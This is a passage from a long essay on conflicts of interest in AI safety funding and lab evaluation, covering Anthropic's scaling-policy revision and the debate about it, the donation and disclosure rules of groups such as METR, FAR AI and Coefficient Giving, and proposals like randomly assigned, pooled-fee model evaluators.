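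Karnofsky's motive doesn't refute his argument, much of which would be just as strong if someone without his ties made it. RAND, a research institute he cites, has said that the strongest protection against theft is not currently possible. Oliver Habryka, who wants Anthropic to stop scaling, agreed that the old policy was unworkable. But readers have to take Karnofsky's word that Anthropic's risk assessments were reasonable despite the pressure, and that the rivals he declined to name would have welcomed a pause. His ties are a good reason to give that testimony less weight.

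A tie can also affect which questions a writer thinks to ask. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving the impression that its promise was binding, but he says little about what the company gained from that impression. The critics focused on that gain. Habryka said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding, often in reply to his complaint that Anthropic was pushing AI forward after suggesting that it wouldn't.

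In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, told Anthropic's staff that people at the company had used the promise to dismiss critics, to recruit researchers who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider strict laws. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, accepted that in 2023 and 2024 staff had made the promise sound much firmer than it was. He called this poor judgement, including his own, and agreed that the policy had played some part in recruitment. But he rejected the charge about laws, because he thought the aim had been to show that such promises worked so that governments would require them.

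Thomas's answer shows that a lab employee can judge his own side severely in public. He also said that many Anthropic staff could read early discussions of a looser policy in January 2025, 13 months before the public heard about it. Discussing a change isn't the same as deciding on it, and the board approved the final version only shortly before publication. But meanwhile, people outside the company were deciding whether to trust or join Anthropic on the basis of a promise that some staff already wanted to drop.

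Karnofsky's critics also objected that he treats weak political support for regulation as something Anthropic has to accept. One of them, I.M.J. McInnis, replied that the company's leaders help create that political climate, and could say loudly that a pause is possible and desirable. Williams and Freund, who came to accept the revision, argue more mildly that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for it. This is the best answer to Karnofsky because it accepts his premises. It became stronger in September, when Amodei told the industry to slow down. The same call might have failed in February, before the attack on Hugging Face changed the mood, but Anthropic hadn't tried it.

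### The exchange between Rob Bensinger and Scott Alexander

In April 2026 Rob Bensinger of MIRI accused effective altruists of playing down the danger of AI. He wrote that "Dario and a cluster of Open-Phil-ish people" seemed to hold a strange set of views. By his account, they expected AI to become vastly superhuman soon but took seriously only the risks they could already see. They asked pessimists to prove that nobody could make AI safe, and asked optimists about diplomacy to prove that governments could cooperate. They also thought worried people should avoid sounding alarmist, to keep their influence for later.

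The blogger Scott Alexander said this was untrue. He pointed out that Karnofsky had publicly said he would probably pause AI if everyone shared his views, and that Amodei had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Alexander thought Karnofsky and Amodei simply disagreed with MIRI about whether anything except a pause could work. He also blamed MIRI for introducing DeepMind to its funders and for drawing Altman and Elon Musk into AI.

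Alexander and Habryka then imagined different worlds without safety-minded people at the labs. In Alexander's, Anthropic doesn't exist, and xAI, Meta and OpenAI race each other with hardly any safety research. He thought a couple of extra years would have been worth little, because the world wouldn't have used them to start taking the danger seriously. In Habryka's, the 200 or more worried people who went to Anthropic instead draft treaties, brief politicians and explain the danger to the public, which persuades the world to act. Neither offered much evidence, though whether founding Anthropic was a good idea depends largely on which of them is right.

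Shlegeris objected that Bensinger had lumped together people who disagree. He thought that Amodei put the risk of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control below 5%, and that Karnofsky, Joe Carlsmith and others who had worked on AI at Open Philanthropy put it higher. He considered Amodei's view badly wrong, but said that the Open Philanthropy group had never pressed him to play down his concerns. He also called Alexander's attack on MIRI unfair. Shlegeris has a stake because Coefficient Giving has funded his organisation. But most of the people he defended had left the funder, and anyone can check his claims about them against their published work.

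Habryka defended the grouping. He thought Bensinger had described Anthropic's leaders reasonably well, and probably the heads of Coefficient Giving and the Centre for Effective Altruism too. He added that Ajeya Cotra, who used to work on AI at Open Philanthropy, had once said similar things. A skeptic asked ChatGPT to search her writing and thought it had found no such statements. Habryka thought its answer partly supported him. He offered to look for quotations himself, but was only about 75% sure she had put any of it in writing.

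Bensinger apologised for his sloppy wording and agreed that many current and former staff of the funder held reasonable views. Alexander withdrew his claim that MIRI was deliberately undermining other safety groups. Both made these corrections in a discussion among people who know each other, so social ties can help people admit mistakes as well as hide them.

A narrower charge against Anthropic survived. Bensinger said he was asking what a typical statement from its leaders conveys to someone who knows nothing about the subject, with the most prominent statements counting most, rather than whether they had ever said anything frightening. Amodei gave his 25% figure when an interviewer asked for it on stage, but when speaking to lawmakers he had described the long-term risks as "abstract and distant". This charge is much easier to test than the original. Researchers could collect everything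 each lab published in a year, weight it by audience size, and ask ordinary readers how worried it made them. Amodei's September essay would raise Anthropic's score for 2026, but not for the years Bensinger was complaining about.

Bensinger, one of effective altruism's harshest critics, had a much milder overall verdict than his language suggested. He thought it about 55% likely that the movement had done more good than harm to the world's chances with AI, and the argument began when someone asked why his estimate was so low.

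### What the critics have at stake

MIRI's Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to their first investor. A defender of MIRI can say that such talented people would soon have found another one. That is very likely true, but Open Philanthropy's defenders make the same excuse for the grant to OpenAI. Anyone who accepts it for one should accept it for the other, unless they can show that DeepMind's funding was easier to replace.

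Critics also gain when events prove them right. After Anthropic's revision, Yudkowsky asked people to notice that he had been right to call the old policy empty. A reader of Mowshowitz's post wanted to give Yudkowsky credit and asked where he had said so in advance, to check the context. In the argument over the OpenAI grant, another critic claimed to have warned since 2018 against trying to change labs from within, but cited the memories of people in the field instead of linking to the warnings. Both critics may well have made these predictions, but they should show where they made them, just as Open Philanthropy should give its reasons for thinking the grant worked.

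Yudkowsky also told people to judge his cynicism only by how things end up, and to ignore promises and early signs of hope. This protects them from being misled, but taken strictly, it means that nothing a lab does along the way can count in its favour. He named one exception to his rule that AI companies always back out of expensive promises. He said that Demis Hassabis turned down higher offers for DeepMind to sell it to Google with an ethics board, but that Google then let him down.

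Funding and friendship affect critics too. MIRI's donors include people who want it to argue for a halt, and Habryka's organisation lost Open Philanthropy's support. One participant in the April argument thought Bensinger and Alexander were wrong about equally often, but felt that Alexander was closer to the truth. The participant suggested that this feeling might be unreliable, because people on Bensinger's side attacked the participant all the time, while the participant never saw the behaviour that Bensinger complained of. Most people in these disputes probably have a similar blind spot, because they know their opponents mainly from being attacked by them.

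### Predictions and outside reviewers

The disputes over Anthropic's policy would have been shorter if more people had written down what they expected. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic once thought there was a substantial chance that the company's commitments would force it to pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on whether this would happen, and Mowshowitz reports that the odds fell to roughly zero. Those odds count against Hubinger's forecast, although a commitment that Anthropic had dropped could hardly force a pause. Mowshowitz also made a prediction, promising to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for a long time at real cost, and he asked readers to remind him.

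Written records also help when people argue about what somebody used to think. Habryka said that Karnofsky, unlike his colleagues, had been consistent about how binding the policy was. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* disagreed, citing Karnofsky's report *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. The title does suggest firmer promises than he now defends. But METR's 2023 post introducing responsible scaling policies already said that a company might carry on if its rivals wouldn't stop, so the record partly supports him too.

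A prediction or promise is useful only if it is specific. Before joining Anthropic, the employee who objected to Ellen's essay began a written list of reasons to quit, and added to it when subjects such as the scaling policy came up. The list included a severe or wilful violation of that policy, and the employee had promised not to count pay or planned donations as a reason to stay. After Anthropic revised the policy, someone asked what would count as a violation if dropping its central promise did not. Karnofsky has a private document about when Anthropic should pause on its own. If he published it, or left a dated copy with somebody outside the company, people could later check whether his standards had changed.

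Fowler wanted objective third parties to review every major decision that the people behind the OpenAI grant had played a part in. A reader asked who these objective people were, a fair question in such a small field. They don't all need to be AI experts. Specialists in start-up finance could estimate how easily DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would have replaced their early funding, and they would have no friends to protect. The same people should assess Yudkowsky's introduction, Open Philanthropy's grant and Tallinn's investment, so that the same standard applies to all three.

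The reviewers would still need help from those who were there. One participant in Fowler's discussion compared his approach with the way hospitals, airlines and Google investigate accidents. Investigators there look for what went wrong and don't blame individuals, because people hide mistakes when they expect punishment. Someone else replied that this works when a boss can order an investigation, and that nobody has that power over Karnofsky or Christiano. The reviewers could offer them a fair hearing in return for their records, but both would have to agree.

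An account of what funders did should also cover the grants they turned down. A third participant pointed out that people notice a bold grant that goes wrong but rarely notice a good project that never got funded. If reviewers look only at failed grants, funders will learn to avoid risks, and the account will still be incomplete.

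## What would reduce the dependence, and at what cost?

In August 2017, five months after it published its page on the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy stopped telling the public by default about personal relationships between its staff and grantees. According to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, it also removed most past disclosures from its website, keeping a few that people had already discussed elsewhere or that were important to the case for a grant. Holden Karnofsky's links to OpenAI are among the disclosures it kept.

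Open Philanthropy said it disclosed less because its views on what the public needed to know had changed, and because some disclosures seemed to invade the privacy of staff and grantees unnecessarily. The privacy concern is fair, since few people would want their employer to publish who they are dating. But outsiders lost the information they needed to check whether friends of the staff got grants more easily.

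### Disclosing a conflict and stepping aside

Staff still have to disclose their relationships internally. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires everyone who investigates grants to keep a list, updated at least yearly, of relatives, romantic partners, close friends, past employers, mentors and financial interests that overlap with their work. The legal team reads the list and recommends how to handle each conflict. Sometimes the investigator only has to tell whoever approves the grant about the conflict. In more serious cases, an independent reviewer assesses the grant or the investigator steps aside.

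Under the policy, no relationship, not even marriage, automatically requires someone to step aside. The legal team considers how strong the conflict is, how biased or unfair the decision might be or look, and whether anyone else could do the review. Asking who else is available is practical, but it makes the policy weakest in small fields, where the person who knows most about a lab often has the most friends there and is the hardest to replace.

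Open Philanthropy's 2025 version of the policy was very similar. The main addition since then discourages staff from joining the boards of nonprofits, especially grantees. Coefficient Giving suggests they attend board meetings as observers or give detailed feedback instead, a change from its approach to OpenAI in 2017.

The present policy might not have changed that grant. Karnofsky would have had to list his fiancée and his housemates, and the legal team might have told him to step aside from the decision. But the lawyers would have been instructing the head of their own organisation, and his subordinates would then have decided. The policy might not have covered Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, because it applies to "team members" and they were advisers.

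The policy bars staff from trading shares in companies on a restricted list, but Coefficient Giving doesn't publish the list, and the ban doesn't require staff to sell shares they already own. The policy also does little about donors' conflicts of interest. Its public summary doesn't mention the investments of the donors whom the staff advise. An investigator with no ties of her own could still be assessing critics of a lab in which her main donor had invested.

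Recusal works best against loyalty to friends and personal financial interests, and it has little downside if a colleague can take over. Disclosing a conflict internally has an advantage over disclosing it publicly, because an approver who learns that an investigator is a lab founder's friend can give the work to someone else. The public can only guess how much to discount the investigator's advice, and in the experiment with the jar of coins, people who learned of an adviser's incentive didn't discount the advice enough. But if everyone at a grantmaker has similar views about the labs, a colleague without the conflict will probably reach the same answer.

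Coefficient Giving could restore some public scrutiny without naming anybody's partner. Each year, it could publish how many grants involved a conflict of interest, how often someone stepped aside, and how often applicants with and without personal connections succeeded. If 60% of connected applicants got money and only 20% of the others did, outsiders would have a reason to ask for an explanation, though the gap wouldn't prove favouritism, because investigators tend to know the strongest groups.

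Research groups can also check for conflicts project by project. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that Jason Matheny founded, reviews its internal register of interests twice a year and whenever a new project begins, according to its *Funding Policy*. It can add a disclosure to the finished report or take someone off the project. Checking at the start of each project catches conflicts that arise between annual updates. Neither CSET nor Coefficient Giving specifically mentions applying for a job at a lab, although that is one of the most likely conflicts for a junior researcher.

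Disclosure also depends on people remembering what to disclose. Transformer's article about Anthropic employees' donations disclosed that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, but the editors had to add later that Longview Philanthropy had donated to Transformer's publisher.

### Refusing money from labs and their employees

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, does not accept contributions from frontier AI companies or, currently, personal donations from their employees. METR has a similar rule. Most other groups either accept some money from labs or have published nothing about gifts from lab employees.

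| Organisation | Money from labs | Money from lab employees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR | None, but accepts free use of models | None |
| Tarbell Center | None | None at present |
| FAR AI | Up to 10% of revenue | No published policy in March 2026 |
| Epoch AI | Paid projects | No rule on its funding page |
| Apollo Research | Market-rate fees, but no separate grants | No rule in its published norms |
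| CSET | Accepts gifts from technology companies | No separate rule on its funding page |

METR's rule has become stricter. In an earlier fundraising appeal for METR, posted in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, elizabethbarnes wrote that it was open to gifts from lab employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as these gifts made up less than half of its funding. That limit would have let the staff of one lab supply 49% of the budget. In March 2026 METR told Transformer that it refused money from AI companies, their executives and "people we work directly with on major risk management decisions", and that in practice it had usually been even stricter.

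METR now can't take donations "made by or at the direction of" anyone employed by a frontier AI company. The words "at the direction of" are needed to cover gifts from donor-advised funds, through which much of Anthropic's wealth will pass.

The rule still has a gap because it considers where a donor works, not what the donor owns. A junior engineer at Anthropic can't give METR $100, but Jaan Tallinn, who led the company's first funding round, could give it up to $2.2 million in 2026. METR also accepts money from Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, and from pooled funds such as Longview's. If Anthropic employees give to a pooled fund and its managers choose METR, some of the employees' money could reach METR without anyone breaking the rule. METR promises to disclose in its assessments any conflict it can't remove, which would help if it applied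 the promise to donors like these.

FAR AI accepts some lab money but limits its dependence on it. Its page *We are committed to transparency* caps income from commercial AI developers, and from charities acting on their behalf, at 10% of revenue, and promises to publish the actual share. If a lab stopped paying, FAR AI would lose at most a tenth of its income. The same cap on gifts from lab employees would suit many groups that can't afford to refuse such gifts entirely.

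Epoch AI has done paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and a small pilot for Anthropic. Before accepting a project, it considers whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it can publish, and it tries to charge at least what industry consultants would. It has also committed to disclosing sponsorship and data-access agreements with companies, which addresses what went wrong with FrontierMath. But Epoch publishes the amounts of its larger donations and not what each lab paid, so readers can't tell how much of its income comes from labs.

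Apollo Research thinks labs should pay for evaluations. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) asks clients for fair market rates, rules out fees that depend on the result, and bars grants or investments from organisations Apollo expects to evaluate. Anyone with a financial interest in a lab must stay out of Apollo's evaluation of it. Charging labs spares charities from paying to inspect very rich companies. But a lab that chooses its own evaluator can hire a different one next time, so even a fixed fee gives the evaluator a reason to keep the client happy.

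Rules about accepting labs' money don't cover most of the money that is coming, which will be from individual employees and attract less attention than a corporate grant. Transformer found in March 2026 that FAR AI, MIRI and the Center for AI Safety had no published policies on such donations. That doesn't mean they accept the money, but each group would do better to decide whether to accept it before someone offers $5 million.

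Refusing money can make it harder for a group to hire or survive. METR has to compete with labs for researchers, and elizabethbarnes wrote that fundraising limited its hiring to some degree because AI companies' pay was rising so fast. METR has since raised a great deal elsewhere, but a new group with no reputation might have to close if it turned down money from the people most likely to understand its work.

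A group that refuses lab money can still face doubts about the donors it does accept. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* reports that opponents of effective altruism have increasingly singled out the Tarbell Center, which funds and trains journalists. The Center replied that it keeps a "strict firewall" between its funding and what its fellows write, and that attempts to discredit the fellows proved why its support was needed. A firewall is a good safeguard, but a lab-funded research group could also claim to have one, and both claims should be held to the same standard of evidence.

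### Selling the shares

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna gave up the chance to profit personally from Anthropic when they moved their stake into a nonprofit. That is a real sacrifice, but it differs from selling the shares. If a nonprofit held $500 million of Anthropic stock and gave away 10% of its value each year, its annual grants would fall from $50 million to $25 million if the share price halved. The charities expecting that money would bear the loss instead of the original owners.

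The transfer therefore addresses personal greed, which was probably never the main worry about two people who had already promised to give away most of their fortune. The charities still have the same interest in Anthropic's success as before. The nonprofit's managers also have to decide when to sell, which gives them a reason to watch the share price and care about bad news. Moskovitz and Tuna could easily reduce suspicion by naming the nonprofit and explaining what it will fund.

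Selling its shares would end a foundation's exposure to their price, but selling early can cost a lot. A foundation that sold $100 million of shares at Anthropic's February 2026 valuation would have missed a gain of nearly $300 million by the flotation, or somewhat less allowing for new shares. That money might have paid for a lot of safety research. But nobody knew in February that the price would rise, and the foundation could just as easily have avoided a crash by selling.

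Some organisations have a reason to hold AI shares. Epoch holds AI and semiconductor stocks as part of a diversified portfolio, so that it will have more to spend in "scenarios when our work matters most". Tallinn defends his investments in a similar way. This makes sense as insurance, because the shares should rise if AI advances quickly and safety work becomes more urgent. But the shares would probably fall if governments stopped AI development, so holding them gives a safety group a small financial reason to oppose a pause.

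Swapping Anthropic shares for a broad mix of technology stocks would make a foundation less likely to favour one lab. It would do much less to reduce any reluctance to support a pause, since a pause could lower the value of all those stocks. To remove that financial interest too, a foundation would need to hold something like government bonds, and it would lose the insurance that technology stocks provide.

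A fixed timetable would make a sale easier to trust. The foundation could announce that it will sell an eighth of its holding every three months for two years, whatever the price, so that its managers never have to judge Anthropic's prospects. It would lose its votes but little influence, because the founders hold a majority. The sale would not change anyone's friendships, and an early backer would still want to believe the investment had been wise.

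### More funders, and different ones

*AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, which Coefficient Giving published under its old name in October 2025, argued that efforts to reduce the risks were "profoundly underfunded" and that additional donors could build a more effective coalition for AI safety. More donors would also help independence, because a group with several unrelated funders can risk annoying one of them. New donors could also support those Good Ventures won't fund, including some right-of-centre policy groups.

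Coefficient Giving has since become much bigger. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training people for the field in 2024. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, its staff expect to direct about $1 billion from Good Ventures to AI work in 2026. The two figures cover different kinds of work, so they give only a rough measure of growth. Still, Coefficient Giving has probably gained influence since it asked others to balance the influence it had. It is hard to blame it, because a funder that thinks the danger is close can't sensibly hold back money just to make its share smaller.

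Employees of Anthropic could provide much of the new money, which would make safety groups less dependent on one donor but more dependent on one company. Suppose that Good Ventures gives $1 billion a year and everyone else gives $300 million, so that Good Ventures supplies 77% of the total. If Anthropic's founders and staff add $1.1 billion, Good Ventures' share falls to 42%, but 46% of the money then comes from people whose wealth depends on Anthropic.

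The donors may also get advice from the same sources. Transformer reports that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice the combined number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab. They are a tiny fraction of Anthropic's staff, so their registrations don't show what most of the staff would fund. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving told Semafor that he had "basically no idea" how large his organisation would become, because Anthropic's donors are separate individuals. An employee who wants to widen the field could let people who disagree with her choose some of her grants, much as Tallinn does with his separate panels.

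A long list of funders can also be misleading. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* says that some money appears in more than one row of its table because funders give to or make grants through one another, but that this makes little difference to the overall picture. CSET lists more than 20 donors, including the Hewlett Foundation, the Musk Foundation and Google's charity, but only Open Philanthropy has given it more than $10 million. Groups should therefore publish amounts along with donors' names, or at least ranges, as CSET does.

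Foundations outside effective altruism can supply money without the same friendships. METR's supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the Audacious Project, a funding scheme at the conference organisation TED. One reader of elizabethbarnes's appeal took METR's success with the Audacious Project as a reason for effective altruists to donate elsewhere. If many people reason that way, outside money will replace effective altruists' donations instead of adding to them. METR's budget would then grow more slowly, but METR would depend less on the community.

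These foundations still need somebody to judge technical proposals. Coefficient Giving's staff say they closed an open call for proposals because they needed the time for other work. A foundation new to AI could avoid relying on the field's usual experts by paying computer scientists and economists with no ties to the field to review applications. These reviewers would take longer, though, and might miss good ideas.

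Unlike donors, governments can provide the legal power to demand access to a model. They also fund some independent work. The UK AI Security Institute supports METR, and the European AI Office pays METR for technical help. But Berger says government safety institutes have struggled to keep staff, and ministers can change an institute's priorities after an election. A government that wants its own companies to win the race also has a secondary interest in a favourable verdict.

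### Breaking the link between payer and reviewer

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the private auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment that changed this arrangement for some plants. The experiment is probably the best evidence that this sort of conflict of interest is fixable.

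Duflo and colleagues found that under the old system, auditors reported 7% of plants as exceeding the legal limit for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, when 59% actually exceeded it. The auditors must therefore have missed at least 88% of the offenders. They typically reported emissions just below the limit. Honest mistakes would have scattered the readings more widely, so the pattern suggests that auditors picked numbers that would let the plants pass.

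Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them from a common pool and had others recheck their readings. A plant could no longer reward a lenient auditor with next year's contract, and an auditor who invented a number risked getting caught. Duflo and colleagues report that the auditors became more truthful, the share of plants with false passes fell sharply, and the plants reduced their pollution. The researchers introduced the changes together, so the results don't show how much each one contributed.

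A similar system for AI could work like this:

1. Every frontier lab pays a fee into a pool that an independent body controls.
2. The body keeps a list of qualified evaluators and draws one at random for each major model.
3. The evaluator follows a published set of core tests and adds its own.
4. A second team repeats a random sample of the tests, and evaluators with serious unexplained errors leave the list.

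The cost would be small for the labs. If six labs each released four major models a year, each evaluation cost $2 million, and a second team fully repeated one in five, the total would be about $58 million a year. That is roughly a fifth of what Dario Amodei alone got from selling shares in Anthropic's flotation. Rechecking one report in five would also be a serious deterrent. If an evaluator slanted ten reports, there would be an 89% chance of a second team rechecking at least one of them.

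Random assignment would reduce evaluators' fear of losing money, since the lab wouldn't control the fee. It would also stop labs from favouring evaluators whose methods suit them. It would do less about evaluators' hopes of a future job at the lab, and nothing about friendships. Access might get worse at first. METR got good terms at Anthropic after years of working with the company, and a randomly chosen team might not have that history.

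Gujarat's pollution audits were also easier to check than some AI evaluations are. A second auditor can take another sample from the same chimney and compare it with the legal limit. A second AI evaluator can repeat a test of how often a model completes a cyberattack, but can't measure in the same way whether a lab's safety plan is good enough. The pool should therefore start with repeatable tests and let evaluators publish their broader judgements separately. There are also few qualified AI evaluators, and their skills differ, so a draw that ignored those differences would sometimes assign a team that lacked the skills needed.

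The biggest obstacle is legal, because the White House accord on AI is voluntary, whereas the pollution audits in Gujarat were part of a regulatory system. Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, told Transformer that paying people to hold you accountable always carries risks, and that companies will find it hard to resist competitive pressure without industry-wide accountability. If only one lab joined a strict pool, it could face a damaging report while its rivals chose more lenient reviewers.

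Some parts of the design could start without a law. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes leading labs, already has an AI Safety Fund, which has given CSET between $200,000 and $499,999. The labs could let an outsider run a similar fund for evaluations and choose between two suitable evaluators by lot. A foundation could also pay a second team to repeat published tests, without needing any lab's permission, on models that anyone can use. Repeating tests on unreleased models would still require the labs to cooperate.

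### Jobs, promises of silence and secure money

A waiting period between jobs would reduce the temptation for trustees and outside evaluators to please a lab that might later hire them. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, for example, moved from Anthropic's trust to an executive post at the company. Anthropic could promise not to hire its trustees or outside evaluators for a year after they finish. They would then have less to gain from impressing the company, although a year is short enough that some would still hope for an offer.

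A waiting period would mainly burden the people who have to wait. If a lab would pay an engineer $550,000 a year, a nonprofit would need $275,000 to cover a six-month gap, and the engineer's knowledge would go out of date in the meantime. Some good people would refuse to become evaluators on those terms. California law also voids most contracts that stop people from taking another job, so a funder in San Francisco couldn't easily impose a waiting period on its own staff. It would be more practical for the lab to promise not to hire them.

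Waiting periods are easier to apply when people move from a lab to a grantmaker than when they move the other way. A grantmaker who hires someone from Anthropic can keep that person out of decisions about Anthropic and its critics for two years. Coefficient Giving makes investigators disclose past employers, but its public policy sets no fixed waiting period. A fixed period would sometimes exclude the person who understands the lab best, though that person could still answer factual questions without recommending a decision.

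A ban on non-disparagement terms would have much smaller drawbacks. OpenAI and Anthropic have both backed away from the clauses that kept some former employees quiet, but a promise to stop using them is weaker than a law or a public contract. Labs could guarantee in employment contracts that nobody will ever lose pay or shares for criticising the company's safety practices. They would still be protected against false statements and leaks of trade secrets. Safety funders should make the same promise to their own staff and grantees, since Open Philanthropy's critics also need to speak freely.

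Such a ban would not remove ordinary confidentiality agreements, which can hide just as much. FAR AI says these agreements often prevent it from commenting on its tests of unreleased models. But it won't sign anything that would stop it from commenting freely on public models, and it has turned down contracts that restricted its right to publish. It may delay publishing a finding to prevent harm, for instance until a lab has fixed a weakness, but not to protect a company from competition. Any group that works with labs could adopt the same rules.

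An endowment would most directly address the fear of losing a grant. A donor gives a large sum once, and the organisation lives on the investment returns. At a 4% annual return, a group that spends $2 million a year needs $50 million. Replacing Good Ventures' $1 billion of annual AI grants would take $25 billion, which is less than a quarter of what Anthropic's founders have pledged, valued at the offer price. The founders could therefore endow Anthropic's critics and make them permanently independent of the company, provided the recipients sold the shares straight away.

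Endowments have serious drawbacks. An organisation that never has to raise money can become lazy or useless without anyone being able to close it. Much of the money would sit in investments for decades, which makes little sense to someone who expects the most dangerous period to come within ten years. The donor still chooses whom to endow, so an endowment can make an existing bias permanent. A grant that covers five years in advance avoids some of these problems. The recipient can publish an unwelcome report in the second year and still have three years to find other support, but it has to show results eventually.

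### What a small organisation can do

A policy group with five staff and a budget of $1 million can't expect an endowment. Recusal won't help it much either, because if one of the five has a close friend at Anthropic, the other four have probably met that friend too. Refusing every gift from people who work at labs might mean losing the money that pays one of the staff.

The group could instead cap combined donations from each lab's employees at 10% of its income, or $100,000 a year, and publish the names of its larger donors and the amounts they gave. It should count donations from major shareholders toward the same cap, to avoid the gap in METR's rule. It could also save a reserve of $500,000, which would let it keep everyone employed for two years after losing a funder that supplied a quarter of its budget.

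A small group could also swap drafts with another that has different donors. Each would read the other's reports on labs the other has ties to, and could publish a short note if it thought a report was too easy or too hard on the lab. This would take a few days of work per report. The two groups might become friends and stop criticising each other, so they should change partners every year or two.

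The group should save a dated copy of every report before a lab or donor sees it, and record the reasons for later changes. Staff will hesitate to soften a finding for a donor's sake if they have to write down why. If someone later accuses the group of this, the group can show what it changed.
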